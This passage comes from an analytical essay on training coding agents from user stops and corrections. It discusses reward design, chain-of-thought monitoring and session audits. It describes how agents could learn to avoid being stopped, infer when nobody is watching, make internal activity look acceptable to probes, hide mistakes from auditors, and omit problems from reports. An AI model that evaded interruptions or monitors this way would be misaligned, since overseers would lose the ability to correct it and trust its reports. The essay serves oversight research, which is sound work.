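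Removing the permission settings from the input would help only a little, because after thirty commands without a request for approval, the agent can tell from the transcript that nobody is approving them. Inspecting a random sample of finished sessions should work better, because the agent cannot tell during a session whether someone will read it later.

Each of Cursor's training cycles uses billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, whereas PVP4Real's robots learned from 2,000 steps. A language-model agent trained at that scale has far more chances to find, while exploring, an unusual behaviour that earns reward. It may also need fewer chances, because it has read about auditors, code review and people who cut corners when nobody checks, while a robot has to discover by accident that its arm can hide a mistake.

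That knowledge may not affect what the model does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a related question by giving models contrasting beliefs and comparing their behaviour. A researcher could do the same with beliefs about whether anyone reads finished sessions. Strong habits can also keep a model from exploring, as with the language models that never found the detour on Leike and colleagues' supervisor grid.

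So coding agents often meet the second and third conditions, which are hard to remove. The developer has much more control over whether an intervention lowers the reward.

### One reward for a whole session

RLIF relies on a value function to trace its penalties back to earlier actions. Many methods for training language models have none. They give one reward to the whole run, and in a simple version the update to the model's parameters is proportional to

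$$(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here *R* is the reward for the run, *b* is the average reward, and the sum covers every token the model wrote. The factor *R* − *b* is the same for all of them. Suppose users stop one run in eight, and the reward is −1 for a stopped run and 0 for any other. The average reward is then −0.125. Every token in a stopped run gets a factor of −0.875, even those the agent used to open the right file, and every token in an uninterrupted run gets +0.125, even those in mistakes that nobody noticed.

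Over many runs the harmless steps average out, since they also appear in runs that nobody stopped, but this takes a lot of data. pueding, in *Cursor Composer 2.5*, notes that a coding agent's runs can exceed 100,000 tokens, so a single reward gives very little information about any one decision. A bad command of 20 tokens is 0.02% of a 100,000-token run. Unnoticed mistakes do not average out in the same way if they rarely lead to a stop.

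A learner that maximises the reward of whole runs has an incentive to prevent any stop that lowers that reward. Langlois and Everitt tested no language models, and the simple method above belongs to the REINFORCE family, whose behaviour they did not fully explain. They did analyse a supervisor who inspects a network's internal activity and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied. An agent that maximises total reward then has an incentive to make its internal activity look acceptable. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the first layer of OpenAI's current monitoring uses probes of a model's internal activity. Whether these probes create the same incentive depends on whether an alert lowers the reward.

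Corrections can avoid the credit-assignment problem because they show where a run went wrong. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a short hint at that point. If the agent has tried to use a tool that doesn't exist, the hint might list the available tools. The model with the hint is the teacher, and training moves the model's choices without the hint closer to the teacher's. This is close to copying a correction, except that no person takes control from the agent.

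In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), Lauffer, Deng and colleagues use a method closer to DAgger. A student model starts a programming task, and a stronger model takes over partway through and finishes it. Training on these runs worked 13% to 14% better, in relative terms, than training on the stronger model's complete runs. The runs include situations that the student's own errors lead to, which is also DAgger's advantage over cloning. Because the supervisor was another model, the experiment does not show whether ordinary users' edits are good enough to copy.

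### Where software is easier to supervise

An agent's transcript can be read later, whereas someone who looks away from a robot may never learn what it did. According to Business Today, OpenAI monitors all reinforcement learning runs and evaluations of its most advanced models, along with internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Some models review the agent's reasoning and tool use, and others can read the full transcript and decide whether to involve a person. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the runs it covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends the monitoring to most settings where people use its frontier models.

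A reviewer that reads every session may still catch too few mistakes. In the example with the glasses, an audit had to catch about 13% of the mistakes that the supervisor missed before careful work earned more reward. A reviewer that recognises only 10% of those mistakes would fall short, even if it read every session.

The transcript may also contain the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before acting. A robot's policy usually offers nothing comparable. In September 2026, OpenAI published training guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they recommend hiding this reasoning from automated graders, the programs that assign rewards, and allowing an alert to pause a training run automatically. The concern is that penalising whatever a monitor catches can teach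 a model to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, as described in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) and OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*.

Developers have had difficulty keeping a model's reasoning separate from its reward. OpenAI discovered that graders had seen the reasoning in some of its training runs, although it found no clear sign that this had made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward while training its Mythos model, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. More reassuringly,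 OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reinforcement learning at current scales does not seem to make models much harder to monitor.

Software also makes it easier to check results without relying on the user's reaction. A program can run tests on the code, and Cursor puts each new version of Composer through its own evaluations before release. These checks have gaps too. Jackson and colleagues mention that a model may learn to split code into needlessly small functions to score well on a complexity measure. Even an edit that stays in the code may be there because nobody has read it.

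Language models also start with a strong prior policy. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which has the same form as the one that kept RIFT's lander on task. The penalty limits how far a model can drift, as long as the starting model stays the same. If each update only has to stay close to the previous version, small changes can add up. For example, if a model were updated every five hours for thirty days, and each of the 144 updates raised the odds of asking a question instead of editing by 1%, the odds would end up about 4.2 times as high. The penalty also preserves the starting model's faults, including any habit of leaving problems out of its reports.

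### What to do with the interventions

Experiments on robots, including physical ones, give good support for copying corrections before penalising the agent for being stopped, but RLIF's results suggest that the choice depends on whether users are better at correcting or at judging. Many people can tell that a program is wrong without being able to fix it, and copying their edits would teach the agent their mistakes. With language models, researchers have tested corrections from stronger models and Cursor has used hints, but none of the studies or company posts described here compares training on users' corrections with penalising the agent when users stop it.

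The case against scoring a stopped run as a failure rests on simple arithmetic and on one simulated lander, which learned to avoid stops although they carried no explicit penalty. Suppose two ways of working would each pass the tests 80% of the time if left alone, but one takes longer, so users stop 25% of its runs and 5% of the other's. If every stopped run counts as a failure, the slower one scores 60% and the faster one 76%, and training will favour the faster one. Discarding stopped runs is no solution either, because an agent about to fail could gain by getting itself stopped, and Composer's broken requests show what can happen when certain runs never count.

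When someone stops a coding agent, the developer can save its workspace, let the agent finish in an isolated copy, and run the tests there, an option mostly unavailable with robots. This measures the reward that would have followed, which truncation has to estimate. The method would not suit a run that someone stopped because an action was harmful in itself. The code might still pass its tests, so that action needs its own label. None of the language-model work described here tests this method. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. This might help show whether scoring stops as failures makes agents ask more questions or report fewer problems.

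Rewarding agents for verified outcomes has the strongest support. HIL-SERL and RECAP used this approach on physical robots and achieved high success rates on difficult tasks, and developers routinely train coding models on whether their programs pass tests. The agent should not be able to change the tests, and the developer should track how many tasks it attempts as well as how many it gets right. By monitoring how often Composer made edits, Cursor found that the model was asking too many questions.

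The evidence for auditing sessions without interventions is more mixed. Reviewing the labels used to train Saunders and colleagues' automatic overseer, then retraining it, prevented most of the deaths that the overseer had been missing in *Road Runner*. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions with its new safeguards, it caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those it missed were all of low severity. These results show that review can find or prevent mistakes that earlier oversight missed, but they don't test whether an agent that could get more reward by hiding its mistakes would stop because of an audit. To test that, a developer would need to keep some of the audit's findings out of the reward, so that training could not teach the agent what the auditor misses.
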